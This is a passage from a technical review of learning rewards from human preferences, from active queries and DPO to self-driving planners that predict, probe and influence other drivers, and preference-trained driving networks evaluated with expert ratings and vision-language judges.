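Active queries generally make people wait, because the program has to update its distribution and search for the next question after every answer. Bıyık and Sadigh measured between 79 and 189 seconds per question in five simulated tasks. They reduced this to between 4 and 6 seconds by generating ten questions at a time from a pool of 500,000 pairs prepared in advance.

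The ten questions that score best individually make a bad batch because they tend to be nearly identical. The most successful of the simple remedies tested starts with 200 high-scoring questions, finds the two most similar, discards the less informative one and repeats until ten are left. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, later balanced informativeness and variety with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours dissimilar items. Batches need more questions overall, because the robot chooses all ten before it gets any answers, but they let several people answer at the same time.

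In the 2018 study, ten people each answered 150 such questions for a driving task and for a tossing task. About 70 questions were enough to produce safe and sensible steering in the driving task. Most participants had similar driving preferences, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road, and another saw some collisions as near misses and accepted them for the sake of speed. Both were comparing short animations, and would probably answer differently if they were passengers in the car.

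### Rewards that aren't straight lines

The mini-golf robot kept aiming near the corners because its reward was linear. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, ran that experiment to test a more flexible reward. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here its only strong assumption is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity between two trajectories is roughly:

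k(A, B) = exp(−θ ‖φ(A) − φ(B)‖²)

When someone prefers one shot, the learner raises its estimate for similar shots and leaves its estimate for very different ones almost unchanged. A larger θ narrows the range of shots that each answer affects. Since comparisons show only differences in reward, the researchers set the reward of one arbitrary reference point to zero. They replaced the Boltzmann rule with the similar probit model, in which errors follow a bell curve. They chose questions by information gain.

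Ten people privately gave the eight golf targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot was not given the scores or the positions of the targets, and its only features were the speed and angle of the shot. It asked 15 questions with each method. The researchers then checked how well each learned reward predicted the person's answers to five random questions, and had the person rate the best shot according to that reward from 1 to 9.

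| Reward and questions | Answers predicted correctly | Rating of the best shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, active queries | 62% | 3.4 |

As the last two rows show, both models predicted people's answers equally well, but the linear model chose noticeably worse shots. It often predicted correctly which of two ordinary shots someone would prefer, but the shot it rated highest had to be at the edge. The sample was small, with ten people answering five test questions each, but the geometry of the linear model explains the result.

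Gaussian processes become slow with many features, and someone still has to choose the features.

### Asking how much better

A slider lets people indicate how strongly they prefer an option. If people answer without error, a plain choice shows which side of a surface w lies on. A slider position short of the end fixes the difference in reward at a particular amount, so w must lie on a surface, which is a much smaller set. The learner also has to estimate how each person uses the slider, because some people push it to the end for a modest difference.

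*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) compared sliders with choices that included an "about equal" option. In two online studies with 18 and 14 people, participants watched videos of a robot serving a drink and answered ten questions per method. The rewards learned from sliders predicted further answers significantly better than those learned from choices. But when participants rated the trajectory that scored highest under each reward, the ratings did not differ significantly. Participants also found the choices slightly easier than the sliders.

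Better prediction did not clearly improve the robot's behaviour here. The researchers suggest the task may have been too simple to show a difference. Many slightly different sets of weights can lead to the same best trajectory, so once the learner has found that trajectory, more precise weights change nothing the person can see.

### Neural reward models and RLHF

All these methods need a person to choose the features. Christiano, Leike and colleagues dropped that requirement in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by using a neural network as the reward function. People compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and the researchers trained the network to minimise:

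loss = −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) as the probability of the person's actual choice. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning program trained a policy to score well on the current reward, and the policy's latest behaviour supplied new clips to compare. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, and a person could hardly have demonstrated a backflip with that body.

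A neural network has far too many weights for the careful calculations in the worked example, so Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and asked people about the clips on which the networks disagreed most. This crude substitute for information gain made learning worse on some tasks. A network is also harder to inspect. Bıyık and Sadigh's model had only four weights, so they could see which two of their participants had unusual views on collisions.

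Fitting a reward model to human comparisons and then training a policy on it is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Zhao's lecture describes these techniques as key to training models like ChatGPT. For language models, the options are two replies to the same prompt, and the policy is the language model itself. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from a reference policy, which is the model as it was before this stage:

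maximise E[R(ξ)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference π_ref, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty, like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, keeps the policy near behaviour that the reward can score reliably.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known form:

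π*(ξ) = π_ref(ξ) exp(R(ξ)/λ) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives R(ξ) = λ log[π*(ξ)/π_ref(ξ)] + λ log Z. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term with Z, which nobody could compute, cancels out. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy:

loss = −log σ(λ log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − λ log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

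Training on this loss is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). It makes the chosen option more probable relative to the rejected one, starting from the reference. Suppose the policy has doubled the probability of the chosen option and halved that of the rejected one. With λ = 1, it now implies that a person would make this choice 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 it implies only 53 per cent, so if people in fact agree more often than that, training will push the policy further from the reference. (The original paper writes β for λ, but this is not the rationality parameter.)

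DPO is simpler than RLHF because it needs no reinforcement learning. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while RLHF can use its reward model to score new behaviour as the policy produces it. DPO also doesn't produce a separate reward function that the designer could examine or transfer to a different robot.

### What robots use now

Recent robot learning borrows from both approaches. For example, Cai and colleagues' method for learning from takeovers is closely related to DPO. In *GRAPE* (2024), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues applied a DPO-style loss to whole trajectories of vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Researchers have also applied DPO to driving policies. Active queries with small reward models remain useful when the person has little time and the preference is individual,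 as with an exoskeleton's gait.

A machine can also answer the questions in place of a person. Biyik and colleagues note that the Boltzmann choice model has worked with comparisons from vision-language models, which are neural networks that take in both images and text. In *RL-VLM-F* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues gave such a model a written description of a task and two images from the robot's attempts, and asked which image was closer to the goal. They then trained a reward network on its answers in the usual way.

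This removes most of the burden of asking, so the one-bit limit matters much less. It works best when the goal is easy to put into words and visible in an image, such as a folded cloth. To learn how close a particular passenger likes to pass a lorry, the robot still has to ask that passenger.

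## How do preference models help a self-driving car predict and influence other road users?

A driver who needs to get into a full lane rarely waits for a gap. They edge over, and somebody behind usually makes room. A self-driving car can't do this if it treats other cars as moving obstacles. Such a car predicts where the others will go without accounting for how their drivers will react to it, then looks for a path that stays clear of them. If the predicted traffic leaves no room, it waits. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes the result as cars that avoid obstacles well but let everyone else merge first.

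### Planning around the driver's reply

In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) built a planner that accounts for how a human driver reacts to the car. It uses two reward functions, R_R for the car and R_H for the human driver. The researchers wrote R_R themselves and learned R_H by IRL from one person driving in a simulator among automated cars on fixed routes. The features were distance from the road's edges and from the middle of the lane, speed relative to the limit, heading, and closeness to the other car.

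In principle, the car and the driver each try to influence the other, which makes the situation a game. Solving that game takes far too much computation, and Sadigh points out that people don't work out equilibria in everyday life anyway. The planner therefore assumes that the driver knows the car's plan u_R for the next short stretch of road and chooses the best reply:

u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(u_R, u_H)

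The car chooses the plan that works out best for itself, given that reply:

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

This puts one optimisation inside another. To improve its plan, the car has to know how the reply would shift if the plan changed slightly. At the best reply, the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero, and it has to stay zero as the plan changes. Differentiating that condition gives:

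du_H*/du_R = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

The car uses this to climb towards a better plan, carries out the first step, and plans again.

For a toy example, let m be how far the car moves into the next lane, from 0 to 1, and let d be how much the driver in that lane slows down. The driver dislikes slowing down and dislikes a tight gap:

R_H = −d² − (4m − d)²

The best reply is d = 2m. The car wants to change lanes but also dislikes a tight gap:

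R_R = 6m − (4m − d)²

A car that assumes the driver won't react sets d to 0 and moves 0.19 of the way over. A car that assumes the driver will react with d = 2m moves 0.75 of the way, because it expects the driver to provide half of the space.

### What the car did, and what people did

The planner produced some recognisable signals and manoeuvres, although Sadigh and colleagues hadn't programmed any. The car merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and it blocked two lanes to make a driver move to a third. At a four-way stop, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first.

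The researchers tested these manoeuvres on ten licensed drivers, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple simulator seen from above. In the control condition, the car had a reward similar to the one learned from the human driver. In the other condition, they added a term for the effect they wanted, such as a penalty on the human's squared speed.

People drove significantly slower when the car had the speed penalty (F(1, 160) = 228.5, p < 0.0001). They moved further towards whichever side the car's reward favoured (F(2, 227) = 55.6, p < 0.0001). Significantly more people went first at the junction (χ²(1, 129) = 106.4, p < 0.0001). Their reactions were in the intended direction but did not quite match those of the simulated ideal driver.

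This is good evidence that a car can influence what people do in a simulator. It is weaker evidence that the car makes better progress, because the extra term rewarded it for the influence itself. However, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, report that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

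### Nudging to find out who is driving

The lane change in the toy example works only if the other driver is attentive. If the driver is looking at a phone and doesn't slow down, moving 0.75 of the way over earns the car −4.5, and staying in its lane would have been better. The car can't learn which kind of driver it is dealing with by staying in its lane, because both kinds keep their speed when m is 0, but it might find out by moving over a little.

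Sadigh added this idea to the planner by giving the car a belief b about the driver's reward weights and rewarding it for becoming more certain:

total reward = r_R + λ [H(b now) − H(b after the driver's reaction)]

H is entropy, as with active queries, and λ sets how much the car values information. Suppose an attentive driver visibly brakes at a nudge 80 per cent of the time and a distracted one 10 per cent. If the car starts out thinking the two are equally likely, the probability that the driver is attentive rises from 50 to 89 per cent if the driver brakes and falls to 18 per cent if not.

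In Sadigh's version, the distracted driver had the same reward as the attentive one, but with less weight on avoiding collisions. (This treats distraction as a preference, which is fine for prediction, but it would be strange to act on that preference for the driver's benefit.) The car learned to nudge into the driver's lane, brake lightly in front of them, and inch forward at an intersection.

Eight people then drove against it, sometimes paying attention and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Whether drivers were attentive or distracted, the probing car assigned a higher probability to their true state than a car that only watched. It also backed off when people were distracted, for example by returning to its own lane. Across both versions of the car, the average probability assigned to "attentive" was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones, so the estimates were still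 quite uncertain.

The probes were not always safe. Sadigh reports that the car's ordinary reward function was inadequate, and that the car sometimes got dangerously close to the person's car, collided with it or left the road. The probes work by creating a small danger that an attentive driver will correct, which is a problem because the driver may be looking at a phone.

In simulation, a self-driving car slowed down and shifted aside to find out whether another driver wanted to merge. The driver completed the merge sooner because of the extra room, even though the car was not rewarded for helping.

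### Do drivers reply as the model expects?

The model assumes that drivers know the car's plan. Sadigh defends this assumption by arguing that the plan is short enough for them to guess, but she accepts that the model would fail in adversarial situations. The model also applies one person's reward to everybody, so the probing version needs several rewards.

*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) compared the IRL-based driver model from an existing planner of this type with natural human driving in real traffic. The model got the driver's tactical behaviour, roughly the choice of manoeuvre, right in only 40 per cent of its predictions. Its finer control of the car was also inconsistent with what people did.

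A mistake here matters more than it would in a cautious planner, because the car relies on the other driver to make its plan safe. Sadigh searched for and found human behaviour that stayed within an estimated error bound of the learned reward and still led to a crash.

One response is to use the nested model less often. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) switches between it and simpler models, including one in which the person chooses first and the car plans around that choice. This mainly saves computation. A car also needs a way to detect when its model of a particular person has stopped working.

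### β as confidence in the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, get such a warning from the rationality parameter β. Instead of fixing β in advance, they treat it as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person at the moment, and update it after every movement:

new P(β) ∝ old P(β) × P(action | β)

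Suppose that, in the model, walking straight on is worth 1 more to a pedestrian than swerving. The chance of a swerve is then about 1 in 22,000 at β = 10 and 49 per cent at β = 0.05. If a robot starts out 99 per cent sure that β is 10 and sees one swerve, it should become 99 per cent sure that β is 0.05. Its predictions then spread out in all directions, and it keeps its distance.

The person may have swerved to avoid spilled coffee that the robot can't see. The robot doesn't need to identify the reason, because giving the person more room is the right response whether they are avoiding a spill, changing destination or confused.

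Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small quadcopter flying past them. They compared a robot that updated β with robots that kept β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked around a spill that the robot didn't know about, the robot that updated β generally kept further away from them and still reached its own goal sooner. When people headed for an unknown goal, it kept about as far from them as the other robots did but finished several seconds faster.

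The quadcopter's planner assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, so the robot alone is responsible for keeping clear. In Sadigh's planner, the driver shares that responsibility. A car could perhaps stop relying on the driver to react when β falls, but we can't tell from an experiment with walkers and a quadcopter how well that would work at motorway speeds.

### When most people choose the worse option

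Lowering β makes a prediction less certain, but it never makes the worse of two options the more likely one, because even at β = 0 each has a probability of 50 per cent. If most people choose the option with the lower expected reward, no value of β fits their behaviour.

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people online to imagine coming to a yellow light on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The light turned red 95 per cent of the time in one version and 5 per cent of the time in another. Most people chose to stop in both, although accelerating had the better expected outcome in the 5 per cent version.

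To model this, Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, a description of choice under risk from behavioural economics. It replaces each reward and probability with a distorted version. For losses:

v(R) = −λ(−R)^b

w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

Here λ sets how much more losses weigh than gains, b shrinks the differences between large losses, and δ distorts probabilities. The Boltzmann rule then applies to the distorted values. With δ = 0.7, a 5 per cent risk counts as roughly 11 per cent. If the late fee were $40, the true expected cost of accelerating would be $25, so a driver should accelerate. The distorted cost is about $55, so the model predicts that the driver will stop.

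The risk-aware model matched people's choices more closely, with a log KL divergence of −5.7 against −3.3 for the Boltzmann model (lower is better). All of the advantage came from the version with the 5 per cent risk. But a closer match is unsurprising, because the risk-aware model has six parameters rather than one, and Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to the same choices they were trying to explain. They acknowledge that the risk-aware model could overfit when data are scarce.

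Their experiment with a robot arm is more convincing, because the model changed what the robot did. Ten people built towers of cups with the arm. A stable tower earned 20 points, and an unstable one earned 105 if it stood but collapsed 80 per cent of the time. People built the stable tower in 75 per cent of trials. The Boltzmann robot predicted that they would build the unstable one and kept reaching for cups they wanted. The risk-aware robot got in the way less, and each person and robot finished the tower faster.

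The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so this "suboptimal" choice gave up an average of one point for certainty. Calling that a mistake seems harsh. A robot building towers for someone would have to decide whether to respect their wish for certainty.

### How much should the other driver's interests count?

In Sadigh's planner, the driver's reward matters to the car only as a way to predict the driver. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, included it in the car's objective:

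R_J = α R_R + (1 − α) R_H

The selfishness factor α ranges from 0, where the car plans only for the other driver's benefit, to 1, where it plans only for its own. The planner searches for the pair of plans, one for each car, with the highest joint reward. The car then carries out its own plan and uses the other as its prediction of what the human will do.

They recruited 21 people to drive a simulated car with a keyboard. The person and the automated car started side by side, and each had to move into the other's lane before the road ended. The researchers tried six values of α over 325 recorded trials. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each car failed to change lanes in time.

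| α | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 15.2 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 |
| Automated car | 52.2 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

Each setting had around 54 trials, so most of these differences amount to a few trials. But people also changed lanes significantly faster at α = 0.6 than at α = 1, and the automated car did at least as well as when it was selfish.

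People rated the car as less considerate as α rose, except that they gave the completely unselfish car the worst ratings. That car had no preference for either lane, so it wandered between them even after the person had finished merging.

In this planner, α sets both how much consideration the car shows the person and how the car expects the person to behave. At α = 1, the car is selfish and predicts that the person will drive so as to help it. Bansal and colleagues think the selfish car did worse because this prediction was wrong and the car kept having to change its plan. So 0.6 may be the best description of how people drive rather than the best amount of consideration to show them. Using one value for the prediction and another for the objective would separate the two effects.

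The toy example allows this. Suppose the driver always replies in their own interest, with d = 2m, and only the car's objective changes.

| The car's plan | Distance moved over | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the driver as a moving obstacle | 0.19 | 0.98 | −0.28 |
| Anticipates the reply, counts only itself | 0.75 | 2.25 | −4.50 |
| Anticipates the reply, counts both equally | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.50 |

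The selfish car's reward is a little over 1 higher than the cautious car's, but the driver's reward is more than 4 lower. The car that counts both rewards still seeks slightly more room than the cautious one.

It would be odd to forbid a self-driving car to take advantage of courteous drivers when merging, since people nudge their way in all the time. Merging in heavy traffic requires somebody to give way, and a car that never tries to move in holds up everyone behind it.

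The selfish planner pushes careful drivers the most and leaves reckless ones alone. A driver who cared more about the gap would slow down more, so the car would move further over. A fleet would repeat this at every junction, and drivers might learn to stop giving way (or come to want different things from other road users, which is a separate problem). Blocking two lanes to move someone who wasn't in the way is also harder to defend than asking for a gap.

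It seems the car should at least include the other driver's reward in its own objective, as well as using it to forecast what they will do. This is hard because IRL doesn't put two people's rewards on a common scale, so weighting them "equally" has no fixed meaning. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both drivers the same simple hand-written reward.

### Predicting without a reward function

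A car can also learn to predict drivers directly from recorded traffic, without assuming that they act on preferences. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared such black-box methods with reward-based ones on a driving task, both when the assumptions about the human are right and when they are wrong, "as they inevitably will be in practice".

A reward function with five weights needs little data and makes predictions for situations that nobody has recorded, but if the model of human behaviour is wrong, more data won't fix it. A large neural network needs much more data and is less reliable in unrecorded situations, but it can improve as data is added, and the amount of recorded driving has grown a great deal since 2016.

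Reward-based prediction has improved too. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used it to predict cut-ins, in which a driver squeezes into a small gap and forces the car behind to brake. One driver decides whether to cut in or stay, and the other whether to yield or maintain speed. Each follows the Boltzmann rule, given how likely the other is to make each choice. Neither driver needs to see the other's plan in this solution, called a quantal response equilibrium, so it avoids one of the least plausible assumptions in Sadigh's planner.

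On recordings from German motorways, Song's best models were right more than 75 per cent of the time overall. The highest precision for cut-ins was 51 per cent, so a car that braked for every predicted cut-in would brake unnecessarily about half the time. A different model had the highest recall, 49 per cent, which means it missed about half of the real cut-ins. A benchmark with a physics-based utility function had a precision of 4.4 per cent. Learning the rewards clearly worked better than specifying them in advance, though the benchmark was originally a model of lane changes in general.

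Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, dispensed with other drivers' rewards altogether. They used a generative model that produces traffic movements step by step, much as a language model produces text. The planner works as follows:

1. Generate many candidate plans by making random changes to the current one.
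2. For groups of similar plans, generate several ways in which the surrounding traffic might respond.
3. Score each plan on speed, on keeping to its route and on the probability of a collision.
4. Average the plans, giving much more weight to the better ones, then carry out the first step and repeat.

The second step replaces Sadigh's best reply with a range of plausible replies. This change matters a lot. Mustafa and colleagues compared their planner with one that predicts traffic before choosing a plan, and with one that considers only the most likely response to each plan. All three used the same generative model.

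| | Range of replies | Predict, then plan | Most likely reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed a lane change | 75% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| Collided when joining from a ramp | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Collided when turning left | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Got stuck when turning left | 5% | 15% | 20% |

The planner that considered only the most likely response crashed more often than the one that ignored its own influence, because it overestimated how likely others were to yield. Training on recorded traffic may contribute to this error. People tend to merge when someone has already started to make room, so a model could learn that other drivers let merging cars in.

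The planner also probed other drivers without a special reward for information, because a small move that makes a driver's intentions clear lowers the estimated risk of a collision. These results come from 20 simulated runs per scenario, in which a rule-based program drove the other cars with varying degrees of cooperativeness, so they don't show how people would react.

Explicit reward models no longer look like the best choice as the main way to predict traffic where there is plenty of data. They remain useful for predicting rare manoeuvres such as cut-ins, and for describing an individual driver compactly from a few seconds of movement, as in SocialTraj. They can also estimate how much a driver minds braking to let the self-driving car in, which a considerate car needs to take into account. A generative predictor can estimate the chance that the driver will brake, but not how much the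 driver minds.

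## How are human preferences used to decide how a car itself should drive?

A car that can predict how someone drives could also drive that way for them. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would like this.

Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They came back on a later day as passengers and experienced parts of the route in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was their own. They changed the scenery and smoothed out the steering because some people in a pilot study had recognised their own drives from quirks of the simulator. Participants then rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how closely it resembled their own.

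The researchers measured defensiveness by features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed in turns. On average, people preferred a more defensive driving style than their own (t(1, 60) = −2.58, p = 0.012). The difference was significant in two of the four test tasks (a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn at traffic lights). In another lane-change task, people on average chose a more aggressive style than their own.

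In each task, 80 to 93 per cent of participants preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style that was. Commenting on a recording of their own driving, one participant complained that the car "gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

The study was small, and its main test counts several choices by the same person as separate data points, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The simulator also didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking. I would be surprised if another study found an effect of exactly the same size, but the argument depends only on there being some difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven.

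If Basu and colleagues had run IRL on the first session, a good model would have predicted how closely each student follows the car in front. A car that maximised the learned reward would then have followed just as closely, which is closer than many of the students liked as passengers. More recordings would only have made the model better at reproducing those gaps. The same gap can feel quite different to a passenger, who, unlike the driver, doesn't know when the car is about to brake.

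This also means that people can't simply demonstrate the driving they want. In *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu (2019) therefore used comparisons and asked people which feature mattered most to each choice. In a lab study, most participants preferred the driving learned with this extra question to the driving learned from comparisons alone.

### What imitation leaves out

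Many recent systems are end-to-end, meaning that one neural network turns camera images into a trajectory. Developers usually train the network first to imitate recorded human driving. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the problems that remain after this training. Small errors add up, so a car that drifts slightly from the centre of its lane can end up off the road, and the recordings contain few examples of recovering from such a drift.

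The usual measure of error also poorly reflects how dangerous a plan is. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *DriveDPO* that it treats deviations in opposite directions alike. If a human driver stops four metres behind a lorry, a plan that stops five metres earlier has the same error as one that stops five metres further on, although the second plan hits the lorry.

Comparisons can distinguish those two plans. They can also rank plans that are all safe, which matters more once a network has learned to produce many drivable trajectories. According to Yang and colleagues, the central design choice in this kind of training is how to construct the pairs. The methods below differ mainly in who or what decides which trajectory is better.

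### Asking experts to score trajectories

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released *WOD-E2E*, a dataset of 4,021 clips from Waymo's driving logs, each 20 seconds long. They chose situations that make up less than 0.03 per cent of ordinary driving, such as a flock of birds in the road or a falling scooter. At a critical moment in a clip, expert labellers score three possible trajectories for the next five seconds, each from 0 to 10. At least one must score above 6.

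The Rater Feedback Score uses these labels to grade a trajectory that no rater has seen. The program matches the new trajectory to one of the three rated ones. Each rated trajectory has a trust region around it that allows for small deviations. If the new trajectory is inside that region, it receives the raters' score for the matched trajectory.

Suppose raters give 9 to steering around the scooter, 7 to braking in the lane and 2 to carrying on. A network that brakes gets 7, even if the recorded driver steered. The older measure, average displacement error, would count braking as a large mistake because it uses the distance to a single reference trajectory.

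The score can't show when a trajectory is better than all three. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that the labels are expensive and that, without a public scoring guide, outsiders can't tell what separates a 7 from an 8.

### Training towards a style, or away from danger

TrajHF, the method in Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trains a car towards a chosen driving style. The researchers gather driving in that style, with aggressive driving as their main example. For each scene, the network generates several trajectories, and each gets a reward r for being close to what the human driver did. Training then makes a trajectory more or less likely according to its advantage:

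advantage = (r − average r for the scene) / standard deviation of r

Rewards of −1, −2 and −3 give advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. An extra imitation term stops the network from losing its general driving ability.

The trajectories became more aggressive, but this reward measures how closely they resemble a demonstration. The method therefore amounts to imitating a narrower group of drivers, despite the "human feedback" in the title. That is a reasonable way to get a sporty mode, though it has the same problem that Basu and colleagues found.

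TrajHF also scored 93.95 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that replays recorded scenes while the other road users move as they did in the recording. Li and colleagues credit the design of their network for this result. The benchmark's score, PDMS, is a hand-written formula:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

NC is for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping enough time before a possible collision, and C for comfort. Each runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the formula's result by 100. The formula does not take into account whether a passenger liked the ride.

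DriveDPO uses the same formula to decide which trajectories are better. The network chooses from 8,192 standard trajectories, and its training has two stages:

1. The network learns to give each trajectory a probability proportional to Sim^0.1 × PDMS, where Sim measures similarity to what the human driver did. A trajectory that is a thousand times less similar loses only half its probability, while one with a PDMS of zero gets none.
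2. The program samples 1,024 trajectories from the network and takes the best by this formula as the chosen one. As the rejected one, it takes the trajectory most like the human's among those with a PDMS below 0.3. It then applies the DPO loss to the pair.

The second stage uses DPO to teach the network to avoid trajectories that look human but are dangerous. Imitation alone scored 82.5, the first stage raised this to 88.8, and DPO raised it to 90.0. DPO reached only 89.3 when the worst trajectory was used as the rejected one, so the choice of pairs mattered.

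The improvement looks less impressive in Bench2Drive, a simulator in which the car's actions affect what happens next. DriveDPO successfully completed 31 per cent of routes there, compared with 30 per cent for the next-best method in the comparison.

DPO is a method for learning from preferences, but here people supplied only the recorded driving and the formula, and nobody compared any trajectories. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise labels trajectories "desirable" or "undesirable" by whether a computed reward crosses a threshold.

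### Letting a vision-language model choose

*VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) takes its preference judgements from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose vision-language model. A driving network proposes 12 trajectories for a scene. Gemini receives camera images from the last few seconds, a top-down drawing of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. The prompt tells Gemini to describe the scene, identify important objects, predict their movements and list the risks before it picks a trajectory. Pairing the pick with each of the other 11 trajectories gives 11 comparisons for DPO.

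The researchers compared this with DPO on human labels, which provide three pairs per scene. In both cases, they first trained the network to imitate the trajectory that human raters scored highest. They also tried Gemini's pairs without that first step.

| Training | Rater Feedback Score | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
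| Imitation of the top-rated trajectory | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Gemini's pairs produced the highest rater score. Zhefan Xu and colleagues suggest that human labels are noisy and that 11 comparisons give the network more examples of what to avoid.

That may be right, but the experiment changed several things at once. Gemini judged trajectories that the network had proposed, while the human pairs came from the three trajectories in the dataset. A cleaner test would have people choose among the same 12 trajectories, or have Gemini rank the same three. The two methods also differ by only 0.15 on a ten-point scale, with no margin of error reported, and the human pairs gave a lower displacement error.

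Most of the gain still came from human judgement. Imitating the top-rated trajectory supplied 0.55 of the 0.87 points, and Gemini's pairs added only 0.15 without that step. The result therefore supports using a vision-language model to supplement a limited supply of human ratings, but is much weaker evidence that the model can replace them.

### Whose preferences are these?

The finished network reflects the preferences of the expert raters, whose favourite trajectories it imitated, and the choices of Gemini, which depend on its training and on a prompt that draws attention to hazards. The network wasn't trained on the passenger's preferences. A high rater score means that the network's driving agrees with the experts, which is useful for judgements that most people share, such as giving a cyclist room, but it doesn't measure whether a particular passenger would have liked a larger gap.

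In one example from *VL-DPO*, a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing, and the network trained on Gemini's pairs makes more progress than the cautious earlier versions. The researchers present this as more efficient and human-like, but the pedestrian and the passengers in Basu and colleagues' study might well have preferred the cautious driving.

*DriveCritic* gives some idea of how well vision-language models judge difficult cases. Song and colleagues started from an extended version of PDMS, on which trained human drivers scored only about 0.9 out of 1. The drivers lost marks mainly for making too little progress by the formula's standard and for leaving the centre of the lane. A driver who stays more than half a metre from the centre for over two seconds scores zero for lane keeping, even when leaving room for a stopped vehicle.

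The researchers collected 5,730 pairs of trajectories for which such rules might be misleading. Each pair contains the human driver's trajectory and an alternative. One of the researchers labelled all 1,166 test pairs. The team then trained a fairly small vision-language model to choose between trajectories.

| Judge | Agreement with the researcher |
|---|---|
| Extended PDMS | 41.4% |
| GPT-5, without extra training | 55.2% |
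| Conventional image classifier, trained on the pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% |

The formula's score is low partly because the researchers looked for cases it gets wrong. GPT-5 did only slightly better than a coin toss, but it reached 82 per cent on the pairs that differ only in progress after the researchers gave it instructions distilled from their labelling guide. GPT-5 labelled the pairs of this kind in the training set, so those labels presumably reflect the researchers' own view of good driving.

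DriveCritic may have reached its 76 per cent partly by learning to recognise human driving, which would bring back some of the problems with imitation. The researcher preferred the human driver's trajectory in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, so a judge that could always identify that trajectory and chose it every time would score 78 per cent. For training pairs involving lane keeping, the researchers assumed that the human's trajectory was better. DriveCritic also changed its answer in 18 per cent of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two trajectories.

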